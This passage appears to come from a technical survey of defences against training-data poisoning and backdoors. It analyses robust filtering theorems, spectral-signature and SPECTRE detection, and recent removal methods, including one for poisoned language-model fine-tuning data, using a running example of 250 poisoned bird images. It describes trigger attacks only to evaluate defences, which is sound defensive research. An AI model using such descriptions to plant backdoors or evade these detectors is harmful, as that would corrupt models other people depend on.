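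Diakonikolas and Kane prove that whenever the largest variance is above 1 + 2δ²/ε, the data exceeds four times the clean limit at some distance. Clean points cannot produce that much variance, so the poison must account for a large part of the excess. If the data stayed within four times the clean limit at every distance, the poison could not lie far enough out to add that much variance. They conclude that less than a third of every deleted batch is clean.

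Each batch the filter deletes contains more than two poisons for every clean point. Since there are only 250 poisons, the filter removes fewer than 125 clean images in total, however many batches it deletes. This is the lowest limit on the loss of clean data that any of these theorems gives, and it counts images rather than weight.

The tail condition as written fails for any realistic sample. In 1,024 dimensions, a clean point lies about 32 from the mean in its own direction, but the condition allows only a share of e^(−112.5) of the points to lie that far out, which is far less than one point in 5,000. The textbook chapter notes that meeting the condition could require a sample exponential in the dimension, and it repairs the proof by adding a small allowance to the limit. The theorem also requires ε to be "sufficiently small" without giving a number, so it does not guarantee the figure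 of 125 at ε = 0.05.

If the clean data is assumed only to have bounded covariance, filters that delete whole batches at a cutoff seem unable to reach the best error rate of √ε. The target in one of the chapter's exercises is an error of order √(ε log(d/ε)). With d = 1,024 coordinates and ε = 0.05, the extra factor of √log(d/ε) is about three.

The chapter concludes that a filter must remove some clean points along with the outliers to reach an error that does not grow with dimension. An earlier method for learning linear classifiers removed only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

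### Deleting points at random

The randomised filter deletes a point with score f(x) with probability f(x)/f_max, where f_max is the largest score in that round. If clean points account for at most half the total score, the filter deletes on average at least as many poisoned points as clean ones.

To track the loss of clean points over a whole run, Diakonikolas and Kane use the size of the symmetric difference between the original clean sample and the current dataset, which is the number of original clean points missing from the dataset plus the number of poisons still in it. Deleting a clean point raises this count by one, and deleting a poison lowers it by one. Each filtering step deletes at least as many poisons as clean points in expectation, so the expected count never increases.

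If the adversary has replaced 250 of 5,000 clean points, the count starts at 500, with 250 clean points missing and 250 poisons present. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1/3 chance of reaching three times its expected value. The count therefore has at most a 1/3 chance of reaching 1,500 by the end of the run.

The theorem needs the same limit to hold at every earlier round, because the scores are only reliable while enough clean points remain. We can show this by freezing the count the first time it passes 1,500. The expected value of the frozen count is still at most 500, so the same inequality applies. So with probability at least 2/3, at least 3,500 of the original 5,000 clean points survive every round, a share of 1 − 6ε.

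This is the formal theorem in the 2019 survey. The informal description just before it gives a much smaller loss, at most 2ε of the clean points, also with probability 2/3. For the bird images, that would be 500 points instead of 1,500. The informal figure counts only the clean points that the filter removes, while the formal one also includes those that the adversary deleted. But even for the filter's own removals, this argument supports the 2ε bound only with probability 1/2.

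*Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* tightens the calculation by counting only the 250 poisoned points at the start. The chance that the filter removes more than 750 clean points is then at most 1/3. Otherwise, the clean points lost, including the 250 that the adversary deleted, total at most 1,000, so at least a share 1 − 4ε of the original clean sample survives. The chapter's informal text still repeats the 2ε figure.

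A probability of 2/3 is low for a defence, and raising it makes the limit much weaker. For a failure probability of p, Markov's inequality gives a limit of 250/p clean deletions. At p = 5% the limit is 5,000, which is more than the number of clean images in the dataset, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that level.

### Controlling bad runs

The 40 invented points show how a random filter can delete few clean points on average but occasionally delete all of them. One version of the filter draws a single random number between 0 and the largest score, then deletes every point that scores at least that much. In the first round, the largest score is 2,304. About 34% of the time, the number is at most 784 and the filter deletes both poisons. But 1 time in 2,304, the number is at most 1 and the filter deletes all 40 points. On average, it deletes only 0.08 clean points in this round.

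Drawing a separate random number for each point avoids most of this risk. The chapter leaves it as an exercise to prove that, with separate draws, the probability of ever removing more than a 3ε fraction of the clean sample is exponentially small in ε|S|, where |S| is the sample size. In the running example, that limit is 750 points and ε|S| is 250. The exponent contains an unspecified constant, so the bound does not give a numerical failure probability.

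Diakonikolas and Kane nonetheless see a possible advantage in the single draw. Since the expected count cannot rise, any chance of an unusually bad result must come with a chance of an unusually good one. They also report that randomised filters usually finish in a few rounds on real poisoned datasets, while reweighting can take nearly as many rounds as there are poisoned points. The limit in the University of Washington notes is 501 rounds for 5,000 points at ε = 0.05. A defender who filters a dataset only once may care more about avoiding a bad run than about speed.

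Another remedy is to run the filter again if it has deleted too much. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (Rohatgi and Syrgkanis, 2021) does this when fitting economic models to corrupted data. Its filter uses the single random draw and stops when the largest variance is at most 24 times an assumed limit on the variance of the clean data.

Part of their proof explains why poison that shifts the average a long way gets most of the total score. If the poison moves the overall average a distance m from the clean mean, its own mean must lie 19m from the overall average on the other side, because there are 19 clean points for every poison point. The shift then adds 4,750m² to the clean scores, while the poison scores total at least 250 × (19m)², which is 19 times as much.

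Rohatgi and Syrgkanis prove that with probability at least 8/9, the symmetric difference never exceeds nine times the number of corrupted points. They state a probability of 9/10 in the final theorem, slightly more than the proof supports. At ε = 0.05, the bound allows the filter to delete up to 2,250 clean points but ensures that at least half the dataset remains. The defender can count the remaining points and rerun the algorithm until enough remain. If each run fails with probability at most 1/9, two independent runs both fail with probability at most 1/81.

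Their algorithm also refits the model between rounds, which changes the vectors being filtered. The counting argument still holds, because it depends only on which points are in the dataset. A defender who retrains the network after each round of deletions could use the same argument, but would have to assume that the clean representations have limited variance in every round.

| Filter | Assumption about the clean points | Largest clean loss to the filter at ε = 0.05, n = 5,000 | Probability |
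|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter, deleting batches | Gaussian with known covariance | Fewer than 125 points | Certain |
| Reweighting, University of Washington | Variance at most 2 in every direction | Less than 250 points' worth of weight | Certain |
| Randomised, *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* | Stable | 750 points | At least 2/3 |
| Randomised, Diakonikolas and Kane | Stable | 1,250 points (1,500 with the adversary's deletions) | At least 2/3 |
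| Randomised, Rohatgi and Syrgkanis | Limited variance in every direction | 2,250 points | At least 8/9 |

These are the largest losses the proofs allow, and a typical run may lose far less. Much of the difference between the randomised filters comes from the proofs and the chosen probabilities. Rohatgi and Syrgkanis say they did not try to optimise their constants.

### Turning weights into a training set

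Reweighting has the best guarantee that does not require Gaussian data, but it limits the weight that clean images lose rather than the number of clean images affected. Computing a mean with fractional weights is easy, but a training pipeline usually needs a list of images to keep, and the theorem does not provide a method for making one.

A loss of just under 250 points' worth of weight could mean that the filter removed 249 clean images and left the rest alone, or that all 4,750 clean images lost about 5% of their weight. In the second case, a pipeline that deleted every image with a reduced weight would delete the entire clean dataset. The same rule would delete all 40 points in the invented example, even though the clean points lost almost no weight.

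A defender could delete only the images that lost at least a certain share of their weight. If that share is one half, fewer than 500 clean images can qualify, because 500 of them would already account for 250 points' worth of lost weight. If the share is one tenth, the limit rises to 2,500. Requiring a larger share protects more clean images but also keeps more poison that the filter only partly down-weighted. The poison at 30 in the invented example still had 66% of its weight after the first round, so the one-half rule would have kept it if the filter had stopped there.

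Another option is to keep each image with probability equal to its final weight. The expected number of clean images deleted is then less than 250, with a standard deviation below 16 if the draws are independent. The result is an ordinary training set with nearly the same limit on clean images lost. The defender should compute the largest variance again on this set, since the filter checked it only for the weighted data.

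A pipeline can also multiply each image's training loss by its weight. This avoids choosing a cutoff, but any poisoned image that keeps some weight still influences training.

Removing a fixed number of points gives a simpler limit on how many clean points are lost. Tran and colleagues' rule would delete 375 of the 5,000 images, so it could lose at most 375 clean ones, whatever their distribution. The best randomised theorem in the table allows twice that loss. But the rule deletes 375 images even when the dataset contains no poison, while a filter whose assumptions hold would stop without deleting any.

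## How much poison can remain after filtering?

A filter stops when no direction has unusually large variance. Poison far from the clean points adds a lot of variance, so little of it can be left by then. Poison at a moderate distance adds much less, and the filter can stop with all of it still in the dataset.

### What the stopping rule allows

When a filter stops, let r be the share of the kept points that are poison, and let Δ be the difference between the mean of the kept clean points and the mean of the kept poison. As in the proof of the certificate lemma, the gap between the two means adds r(1 − r)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. The rest of that variance comes from within the two groups and cannot be negative. Once the filter has stopped, the total is at most the stopping threshold ν, so

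r(1 − r) ≤ ν/‖Δ‖².

This inequality holds for any clean points and any adversary. It also holds for filters that reduce points' weights, if r is the poison's share of the remaining weight. But a defender cannot evaluate it without knowing Δ, which the adversary chooses.

Suppose ε = 0.05 for the bird images, each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means is 120. The two means are then almost 11 standard deviations apart. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 5.7 to the variance along the line between the means, so the largest variance in any direction is 6.7. The University of Washington notes set the threshold for this variance at 11, so their filter deletes nothing and all 250 poisoned images remain.

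The estimated mean is still accurate, as guaranteed, because the poison moved it by only 0.05 × √120, or about 0.55. But if both groups were Gaussian, a cutoff halfway between them would separate the aeroplanes from the birds almost perfectly.

A low enough threshold would make the filter start removing images. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), which concerns combining vectors when some of them are malicious, describes filters with thresholds between √20 (about 4.47) and 9 times the clean variance. The defender estimates that variance from separate clean samples. On the bird images, the filter would still stop immediately at a threshold of 9, but not at 4.47. The next table assumes that every clean image stays and that the remaining poison keeps its squared separation of 120.

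| Stopping threshold | Most poison left, out of 250 | Resulting shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (University of Washington) | 250 | 0.55 |
| 9 (*Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, highest) | 250 | 0.55 |
| 4.47 (*Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, lowest) | 146 | 0.33 |
| 2.94 (universal filtering, with δ = 0.11) | 79 | 0.18 |

Each filter may stop when the remaining poison falls to these amounts, but its last round of deletions could leave much less. The lower thresholds also require knowing the clean variance more precisely.

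Greater separation also reduces the number of poisons that can remain. With the threshold at 11, the filter has to act once the poison's mean is more than 14.5 standard deviations from the clean mean. At a distance of 20 it can leave at most 125 poisons, at 50 at most 19, and at 100 at most 4. The last few are the hardest to remove, because a single poisoned image could sit 218 standard deviations from the clean mean without raising the variance above 11. That image would move the mean by less than 0.05.

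In these calculations, Δ is measured on the points that remain, so it can shrink as the filter runs. The invented dataset of 40 points had poison at 50 and 30, which gave a separation of 40. After the first round, only the poison at 30 had any weight, and the separation fell to 30. An adversary can exploit this by placing some poison far out and the rest close in. The filter deletes the far points, the variance falls below the threshold, and the near points stay. A defender who wants to bound r in advance therefore has to assume a minimum separation for the remaining poison, which is a stronger assumption than a minimum separation for the poison as a whole.

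### The spectral signatures lemma

The algorithm of Tran and colleagues always deletes a fixed number of images, whether or not the variance exceeds a threshold. It deletes those with the largest squared distance from the mean along the top eigenvector v, which is the same score the filter uses in a single round. They justify this with a lemma about when the score separates poison from clean data.

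Suppose the clean points and the poison each have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. If ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, the lemma guarantees a cutoff t such that less than a fraction ε of the clean points lie further than t from the overall mean along v, and less than a fraction ε of the poison lies closer than t. In the running example, 6σ²/ε is 120, which is the squared separation at which the filter above deleted nothing.

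The proof begins by showing that v points roughly along Δ. The variance in the direction of Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and v has the largest variance of all directions, so its variance is at least that large. Let s be the distance between the two group means along v. The variance along v is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)s². Putting the two together gives

s² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

In the example, s² is at least 120 − 21.1 = 98.9, so s is at least 9.95. The separation was originally 10.95, so it has shrunk by at most one standard deviation.

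The rest of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that at most a share 1/k² of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from its mean. That share is 5% when k = 4.47. Measured along v from the overall mean, the clean mean is 0.50 away on one side and the poison's mean is 9.45 away on the other. With the cutoff at 4.97, a clean point beyond it must be more than 4.47 from the clean mean, and a poisoned point inside it must be more than 4.47 from the poison's mean. Less than 5% of each group can therefore fall on the wrong side of the cutoff.

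The argument only just works here, because the cutoff has to lie between 4.970 and 4.978. In general, the proof requires (1 − 2ε)s to exceed 2σ/√ε. The factor 1 − 2ε appears because the score measures a point's distance from the overall mean, regardless of which side the point is on. With the constant 6, plain Chebyshev meets this condition only for ε up to about 0.0504. At ε = 0.1, the constant would have to be about 7.4.

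Tran and colleagues state the lemma for every ε below one half, but in their appendix they drop the factor 1 − 2ε. They also claim only that s² is at least 2σ²/ε, although their own algebra gives 4σ²/ε. With the weaker bound, their final step would allow 5.8ε of the poison, or 73 of the 250 images, to fall inside the cutoff. They say they did not try to optimise the constants, and the argument is easy to repair for small ε.

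The lemma is false, however, when ε is close to one half. Take ε = 0.49 in one dimension, where the lemma requires the clean and poison means to be 3.5σ apart. Let half of each group lie one standard deviation above its own mean and half one below. The clean points then lie 0.71σ or 2.71σ from the overall mean, and the poison lies 0.78σ or 2.78σ from it. No cutoff on this distance keeps both error rates below 49%. This failure matters to someone filtering a label that is mostly poison, but not to a defender who expects 5% poison.

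The lemma describes whole distributions. For a finite sample, the appendix raises the required squared separation to 10σ²/ε and requires on the order of d log(n)/ε points, along with limits on how far any single representation can lie from its group's mean. The result then holds with probability at least 9/10. At ε = 0.05, the required squared separation is 200, or a distance of 14.1. Even at that distance, the largest variance would be only 10.5, so a filter with a threshold of 11 would delete nothing. Alternatively, the defender can apply the original lemma directly to the 5,000 images by assuming that the variance limit holds for the clean images and for the poisons actually present.

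### How many images to delete

By the lemma, a good cutoff exists, but the defender doesn't know where it is. The algorithm therefore deletes a fixed number of the top-scoring images, and that number has to be large enough to reach the cutoff.

Fewer than 237.5 (5%) of the 4,750 clean images lie beyond the cutoff, and up to 250 poisons can lie there too. A budget of 488 images is therefore enough to delete everything beyond the cutoff, leaving at most 12 poisons. This budget is about 2ε − ε² of the dataset, so the lemma supports a budget of about 2ε.

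The published algorithm deletes 1.5ε, or 375 images. If 237.5 clean images scored higher than every poisoned image, only 137.5 deletions would remove poisoned images, and about 113 of the 250 would remain.

That worst case uses only the lemma's conclusion about a single cutoff, but the lemma's assumptions imply a stronger guarantee. For 113 poisons to survive, more than 200 clean images would have to outrank them. Most of the poison lies near 9.45 along v, and very few clean images can be that far out.

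To find the true limit, suppose m poisons survive a budget of 375, and let c be the lowest score (as a distance) among the deleted images. Then m poisons lie inside c and 125 + m clean images lie at or beyond it. Chebyshev's inequality, applied to each group, gives

m ≤ 250/(9.45 − c)² and 125 + m ≤ 4,750/(c − 0.50)².

Moving c outwards loosens the limit on the left and tightens the one on the right. No value of c satisfies both limits when m is more than 23. The same calculation for other budgets gives the last column below.

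| Images deleted | Most poison left, from the lemma's conclusion alone | Most poison left, using Chebyshev at every cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (ε) | about 238 | 89 |
| 375 (1.5ε) | about 113 | 23 |
| 500 (2ε) | 12 | 11 |

So the published budget is better supported than the lemma's wording suggests. Going from 375 to 500 deletions lowers the limit on remaining poisons by 12. At most 23 of the extra 125 deleted images can be poison, so at least 102 are clean. All the figures assume a squared separation of at least 120 times the variance.

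They also assume that the defender has the correct ε. If the defender expects 125 poisoned images when there are 250, the 1.5ε rule deletes 187 images, so at least 63 poisoned images remain even if the ranking is perfect.

A defender who does not want to guess ε can delete every image whose score passes some threshold, but the number deleted then depends heavily on the threshold. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tested such rules on label-only backdoors, in which the adversary changes the labels but not the images. Its figures imply about 1,500 poisons in each dataset. For trucks relabelled as deer, one detector compared each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it flagged 2,981 images and caught 91.3% of the poison, so deleting the flagged images would have left about 130 poisons. With a threshold chosen from the shape of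 the score histogram, it flagged 5,746 images, and deleting them would have left about 14.

The same fixed threshold did far worse with another detector, which flagged only 61 images and missed about 96% of the poison. When the poison was dogs relabelled as cats, even the nearest-neighbour detector missed 32% of it at the fixed threshold. It flagged almost as many images as before, so a defender could not have noticed the change from that count alone.

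### How much poison stayed in the original experiments

Tran and colleagues reported 18 ResNet attacks, each with 250 poisoned images. Their algorithm removed every poisoned image in nine attacks, all but one in four, and left 7, 10, 14, 24 and 57 in the other five. In the worst case, the poisoned share of images with the target label fell from 4.8% to about 1.2% (57 of 4,875). With 500 poisoned images, the algorithm left at most seven in any run.

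In the five runs with the most poison left, the attack had worked on fewer than 90% of triggered test images, and the run with 57 left had the weakest attack of all. A network that relies less on the trigger probably separates the triggered images less clearly in its representations. With this budget, the lemma's assumptions also allow fewer than 57 to remain, so that attack cannot have met them.

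Statistics in the same paper suggest that even the successful cases did not meet the lemma's conditions. For aeroplanes labelled as birds, the paper reports a mean shift of 6.19. Its plot of clean and poisoned scores uses 5,000 clean images and 500 poisons. If the statistics are based on the same numbers of images, this shift implies that the clean and poisoned means are about 68 apart, and the top singular value for the clean birds implies a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction. The separation is then about 4 standard deviations, but the lemma requires 8.1 at this share of poison. For cars labelled as cats, the separation is about 5.6 standard deviations.

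The method worked anyway, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for much heavier tails than most real data have. The lemma gives a sufficient condition, which these experiments did not meet. Their success is therefore evidence that the method works on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet and a small coloured mark, but no theorem extends that result to other data.

Tran and colleagues also tried to weaken the signal by merging cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", which increases the variance of the clean representations. Their algorithm left at most six poisoned examples in any of these runs.

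A later test with a different pair of labels was less favourable. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) ran the same algorithm on trucks labelled as deer, with a single altered pixel as the trigger. The algorithm missed 29 of 500 poisons and 147 of 250. With 125 poisons, it missed them all and deleted only clean images.

Hayase and colleagues trace the failures to clean data that vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean birds have a variance of 30 in one direction, perhaps because some photographs show sky and others show grass, and a variance of 1 along Δ. Poison at a squared separation of 120 raises the variance along Δ to only 6.7, so the top eigenvector points in the background direction, where the poison does not stand out. The lemma still holds, because σ² must now be at least 30, which raises the required squared separation to 3,600.

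### One robust estimate, several scores

SPECTRE deals with this by rescaling the data. The defender first projects the representations onto k directions of large variance, then uses a robust estimator to approximate the mean and covariance of the clean points. The defender then whitens the data with a linear transformation that should give the clean points a variance of about 1 in every direction. In the example above, whitening would shrink the variance in the background direction and leave Δ with the largest variance. SPECTRE then scores each image and deletes the top 1.5ε.

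The theorem that Hayase and colleagues quote bounds the error in the estimated mean and covariance, but does not establish which images get a high score or how many poisons survive. It assumes that the clean points are Gaussian and that the sample size is of order d²/ε², times logarithmic factors. With probability at least 9/10, the estimated mean is then within order ε√log(1/ε) of the true mean, and the estimated covariance within order ε log(1/ε) of the true covariance, both in suitably scaled units.

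Even the part about estimation does not apply to the paper's data, because there are too few images. The representations have 4,096 coordinates, so d²/ε² is about 6.7 billion at ε = 0.05, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 clean images per label. Even if the unspecified constant were 1 and the logarithms were ignored, 5,000 images would be enough for only three dimensions. The paper acknowledges this shortage, which is one reason for the projection. The method tries many values of k and uses the one that gives the highest average score after cleaning.

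Even with a good estimate of the clean covariance, the defense still needs a way to score the whitened points. The squared length of the whitened vector weights all k directions equally, while the squared projection onto the top eigenvector uses only one. SPECTRE uses a score between the two, called the quantum entropy (QUE) score, which gives each direction a weight that grows exponentially with its variance. A parameter α sets how fast the weight grows. Setting α to 0 gives the squared length, and letting it grow without limit gives the squared projection onto the top eigenvector. At α = 4, the setting in all of SPECTRE's experiments, the top direction has about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1, and a direction with half the top direction's excess variance has about 7 times.

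Hayase and colleagues compared these scores using the same whitening and budget. In attacks with two or three pixels, each poisoned training image carries one of the pixels, and the adversary puts all the pixels on the test images. This spreads the poison over several directions.

| Attack | Poisons | Left with squared length | Left with QUE, α = 4 | Left with top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
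| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

(The paper's full results list 13 poisons left, and not 30, for a two-pixel attack with the same description.)

In the one-pixel attack, filtering with the same robust estimate of the mean and covariance leaves either 0 or 118 poisons, depending on the score used to rank points. An error bound on that estimate would be the same in both cases. Scoring by the top direction did badly because the poisoned representations varied widely in many directions. The top eigenvector pointed 35.7 degrees away from the true separation, and many poisons overlapped with clean points along it. The spectral signatures lemma rules this out by assuming that the poison's variance is at most σ², but an adversary need not satisfy that assumption.

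Squared length has the opposite weakness. In the three-pixel attack with 62 poisons, the poison stood out in only one direction, and ordinary variation in the other directions hid it. QUE scoring did best or tied for best in every row, but this comes from a few attacks, each with one training run.

Robust estimation helped with removal. Of 500 poisons with three pixels, the full method caught 490. It caught 336 when the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data replaced the robust estimate, and 153 with no whitening. The ordinary covariance includes the poison's own variance, so whitening with it partly erases the poison's signal.

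The removal budget mattered less. In three pixel attacks, Hayase and colleagues varied the number of images they deleted, up to twice the number of poisons. Deleting more images than there were poisons caught few additional poisons. Those that remained had scores too low to be removed with a moderately larger budget.

In the main tests by Hayase and colleagues, SPECTRE caught nearly all the poisons, but its results were more uneven on nine other pairs of labels with one-pixel and three-pixel triggers. For frogs labelled as birds with three pixels, it caught 300 of 500 poisons in one test and none of 125 in another. For deer labelled as automobiles, it also caught none of 125. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network merges the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer than the one they examined, so the defence can no longer separate them.

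Later attacks, including one called Adap-Blend, broke the assumption that poisoned and clean representations are well separated.

### Theorems about removal since 2025

Several recent papers prove results about the poison itself rather than about a mean. Each replaces the separation assumption with another condition on the attack or on a detector's scores.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives each example two scores, one to detect poison with changed labels and one to detect poison with correct labels, and flags the example if either score passes a threshold. The theorem assumes that the relevant score misses a poisoned example with probability at most α. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent draws falls far from its expected value, then implies that the share of poisoned examples caught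 is unlikely to be much below 1 − α.

With 250 poisoned examples and α = 0.05, the defence has a more than 99% chance of catching at least 85% of them, which would leave at most 37. A similar bound limits how many clean examples it flags. According to the paper, the theorem covers only how well the defence separates poisoned from clean examples, not the attack success rate or clean accuracy after fine-tuning.

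The strength of this result comes mostly from α, the assumed miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality transfers that rate from a population to a sample, but doesn't justify setting it at 5%. It also requires that the poisoned examples be drawn independently and that the scores be fixed without reference to them. Neither condition holds if an adversary studies the detector and then designs all 250 images together.

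*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proves that filtering can leave no poison in one setting, where each training example is corrupted with probability one half. The method fits a linear model to every subset of a fixed size, smaller than half the data, and keeps the subset whose model has the lowest loss on a set of target examples. As the magnitude of the corruption goes to infinity, the probability that the chosen subset is entirely clean approaches the probability that a clean subset of that size exists, which is very close to 1 for large datasets.

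The stopping-rule inequality behaves the same way, since ν/‖Δ‖² goes to zero as the separation grows. In both cases the adversary chooses how large the corruption is and has no reason to make it enormous. The search is also impractical, because there are about 10^1,459 ways to choose 2,000 images from 5,000.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) try to avoid assumptions about how the attack works. They argue that poisoning that really changes a model must leave a statistical dependence between the clean and poisoned data, and that a test can find it in polynomial time. They contrast this with the verified algorithm from Khaddaj and colleagues, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Their method, the Conformal Separability Test, has a bound on the rate of missed poison, and the rate they measured in experiments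 was lower than the bound.

The general claim is weaker than the title might suggest. It is that, if a data source was clean at some point, a test can tell whether someone has since attacked it "with probability better than pure guessing". Such a test applies to the source as a whole, so it could succeed and still leave a defender unsure which of the 5,000 images to delete. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the theorem from Pichler and colleagues that every detector fails against some attack. The restriction to effective poisoning may explain the difference, but until someone shows how the two results fit together, a defender should not treat the newer one as a universal guarantee.

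*RPP* certifies individual examples. It adds random noise to an input many times and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger tends to hold the prediction steady, so the method flags inputs whose predictions change unusually little. It sets the threshold using examples known to be clean, which gives a probabilistic limit on false alarms. If every poisoned image met the certified condition, the method would remove them all. But the defender first needs clean examples and a preliminary model that has already learned the backdoor.

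*RPP* also says that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier work certifies the identification and removal of poisoned training examples in backdoor attacks. That claim is too broad, because Khaddaj and colleagues proved such a result in 2023 for the ideal version of their algorithm.

In experiments, defences now remove more poison than the theorems guarantee. *SCR* (2026) reports catching at least 98% of the poison in every setting it tested, across three image datasets, with average false-positive rates below 2%. At a 98% catch rate, at most five of the 250 poisoned bird images would remain. Every older defence in the comparison failed against at least one attack on each dataset. Against the Adap-Blend attack, *SCR* caught more poison than another defence, AGPD, and wrongly flagged 0.30% of the clean images, compared with 33.43% for AGPD.

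For language models, *GradSentry* (2026) scores each fine-tuning example by the spectrum of its own gradient, the vector of changes the example would make to the model. It reports catching all the poison at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. When at most 5% of the data was poisoned, its average F1 score, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are poison, was 82.38%. With all the poison caught, this means roughly three clean examples were flagged for every seven poisoned ones.

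Some older methods still do well when there is a lot of poison and it is well separated from the clean data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested one that splits each label's representations into clusters. The test used chest X-rays, and 28% of the images with the target label were poisoned. Over five training runs, the method caught between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. At 28%, poison adds 0.20‖Δ‖² to the variance, about four times the 0.0475‖Δ‖² in the bird example.

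## Which clean examples are discarded, and at what cost?

The filter theorems limit how much clean data a defender loses, but not which images are lost. Unusual clean images, like poison, can lie far out in a direction of large variance.

### Rare subgroups in the tail

An uncommon kind of bird adds variance in the same way as poison does, in proportion to its squared distance from the other birds.

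Suppose 95 of the 4,750 clean birds, or 2%, are ostriches. Along one direction, the other clean birds have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, all the ostriches are at 7, and all 250 poisons are at 16. The clean variance is then 1.94, within the limit of 2 assumed in the University of Washington notes. The overall variance is 13.8, which is above the notes' threshold of 11, so the filter starts removing weight.

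After one round, the poisoned images have lost all their weight and the filter stops. Each ostrich image has lost 16% of its weight, compared with an average of 0.8% for the other bird images. In total, the clean images have lost weight equivalent to 54 images, far below the guaranteed limit of 250. The filter could have removed every ostrich image and still stayed within that limit.

Deleting a fixed number of images discards more of the ostrich images. A defender who deletes the 375 highest-scoring images, as Tran and colleagues would, removes 250 poisoned images, all 95 clean ostrich images and 30 clean images of other birds. Ostriches make up 2% of the clean images but 76% of the clean images deleted.

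### Measured effects on minority groups

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured this kind of loss with EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes examples during training if their gradients are isolated from the others. They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 bird pictures in which few water birds appear on land, and on a tenth of CelebA, a set of face photographs in which few blond people are men. The attacks poisoned 1% or 2% of the training images.

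EPIc removed the rarest group at about the same rate as the poison, and always removed the common groups more slowly. To find out how much this hurt the model, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared EPIc with a version that could never remove a minority example. They measured worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

| Dataset and attack | Worst-group accuracy, minority protected | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary EPIc |
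|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one subgroup | 59.1% | 55.3% |
| Waterbirds, attack on chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% |

On CelebA, overall accuracy was 93.9% with the minority examples protected and 94.0% without protection, so a defender who checked only overall accuracy would have missed a 14-point loss. Protection weakened the defence only slightly, raising the attack success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. But it requires labels showing which examples belong to the minority, and defenders usually lack them.

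This is weak evidence about the filters discussed so far, because EPIc uses gradients rather than the variance of representations, and each result averages only three runs. On Waterbirds, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

The same experiments included Just Train Twice, a method designed to help minority groups. It trains one model, finds the training examples that model gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training a second. On CelebA it selected 96.7% of the blond men but also 99.9% of the poison, because both were hard for the first model to learn.

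Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, mislabelled poison taken from the group the model recognises best has a higher loss than examples from any legitimate group. They present this as a failure of methods that rank examples by loss, because any rule that boosts high-loss examples will boost the poison first. But the theorem helps a defender who deletes high-loss examples. Such a defender would delete the poison before any minority examples, and could keep all of the minority examples by choosing the number of deletions well.

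The conditions are strict. For a poisoned example to have a higher loss than a clean one with 95% probability, the standard deviation of the model's confidence in the given label must be at most 8% of the gap between the two groups' average confidence.

### The cost of a fixed budget

Because the label the adversary chose is unknown, Tran and colleagues' algorithm deletes a fraction 1.5ε of the images under every label. With ten labels of 5,000 images each and ε = 0.05, that is 375 images per label, or 3,750 in all. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so the algorithm deletes at least 3,500 clean images, or at least 14 for every poisoned image it removes. The nine labels without poison account for 3,375 of the clean images deleted.

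When a label contains no poison, the top eigenvector is the direction in which its clean images vary most, and the algorithm deletes the images at both ends of that direction. When Tran and colleagues combined cats and dogs into one label, they reported how much poison remained and the accuracy after retraining, but not whether the algorithm deleted mostly cats or mostly dogs.

We can't settle this from their overall accuracy figures. In the attacks with 250 poisoned examples, accuracy after removal and retraining was between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. If 2% of the birds in the test set were ostriches, they would make up 20 of its 10,000 images. Misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the variation between these runs.

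Some earlier defences deleted much more. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) studied rules that discard points too far from the centre of their class, with the cutoff set to remove 30% of the data. With 5,000 birds, such a rule would delete 1,500, at least 1,250 of them clean.

### Masking and swamping

Statisticians have long had names for both mistakes. *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (2019) defines masking as failing to flag an outlier, and swamping as flagging a point that is not an outlier.

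These definitions depend on what counts as an outlier. In 1993, Davies and Gather defined an outlier as any point in a region far out in the tails of the assumed clean distribution, regardless of where the point came from. A method that applied this definition without error would delete a clean image of an ostrich that fell in that region and keep a poisoned image near the average bird.

*Outliagnostics* (2019) defines masking and swamping by what happens when a point is deleted. One outlier masks another if the second stands out only after the first is deleted. In the invented dataset of 40 points, the poisoned point at 30 is at first 3.1 standard deviations from the mean, because the poisoned point at 50 inflates the standard deviation. Deleting the point at 50 raises that distance to 6.0 standard deviations. An outlier swamps another point if that point stands out only while the outlier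 is present.

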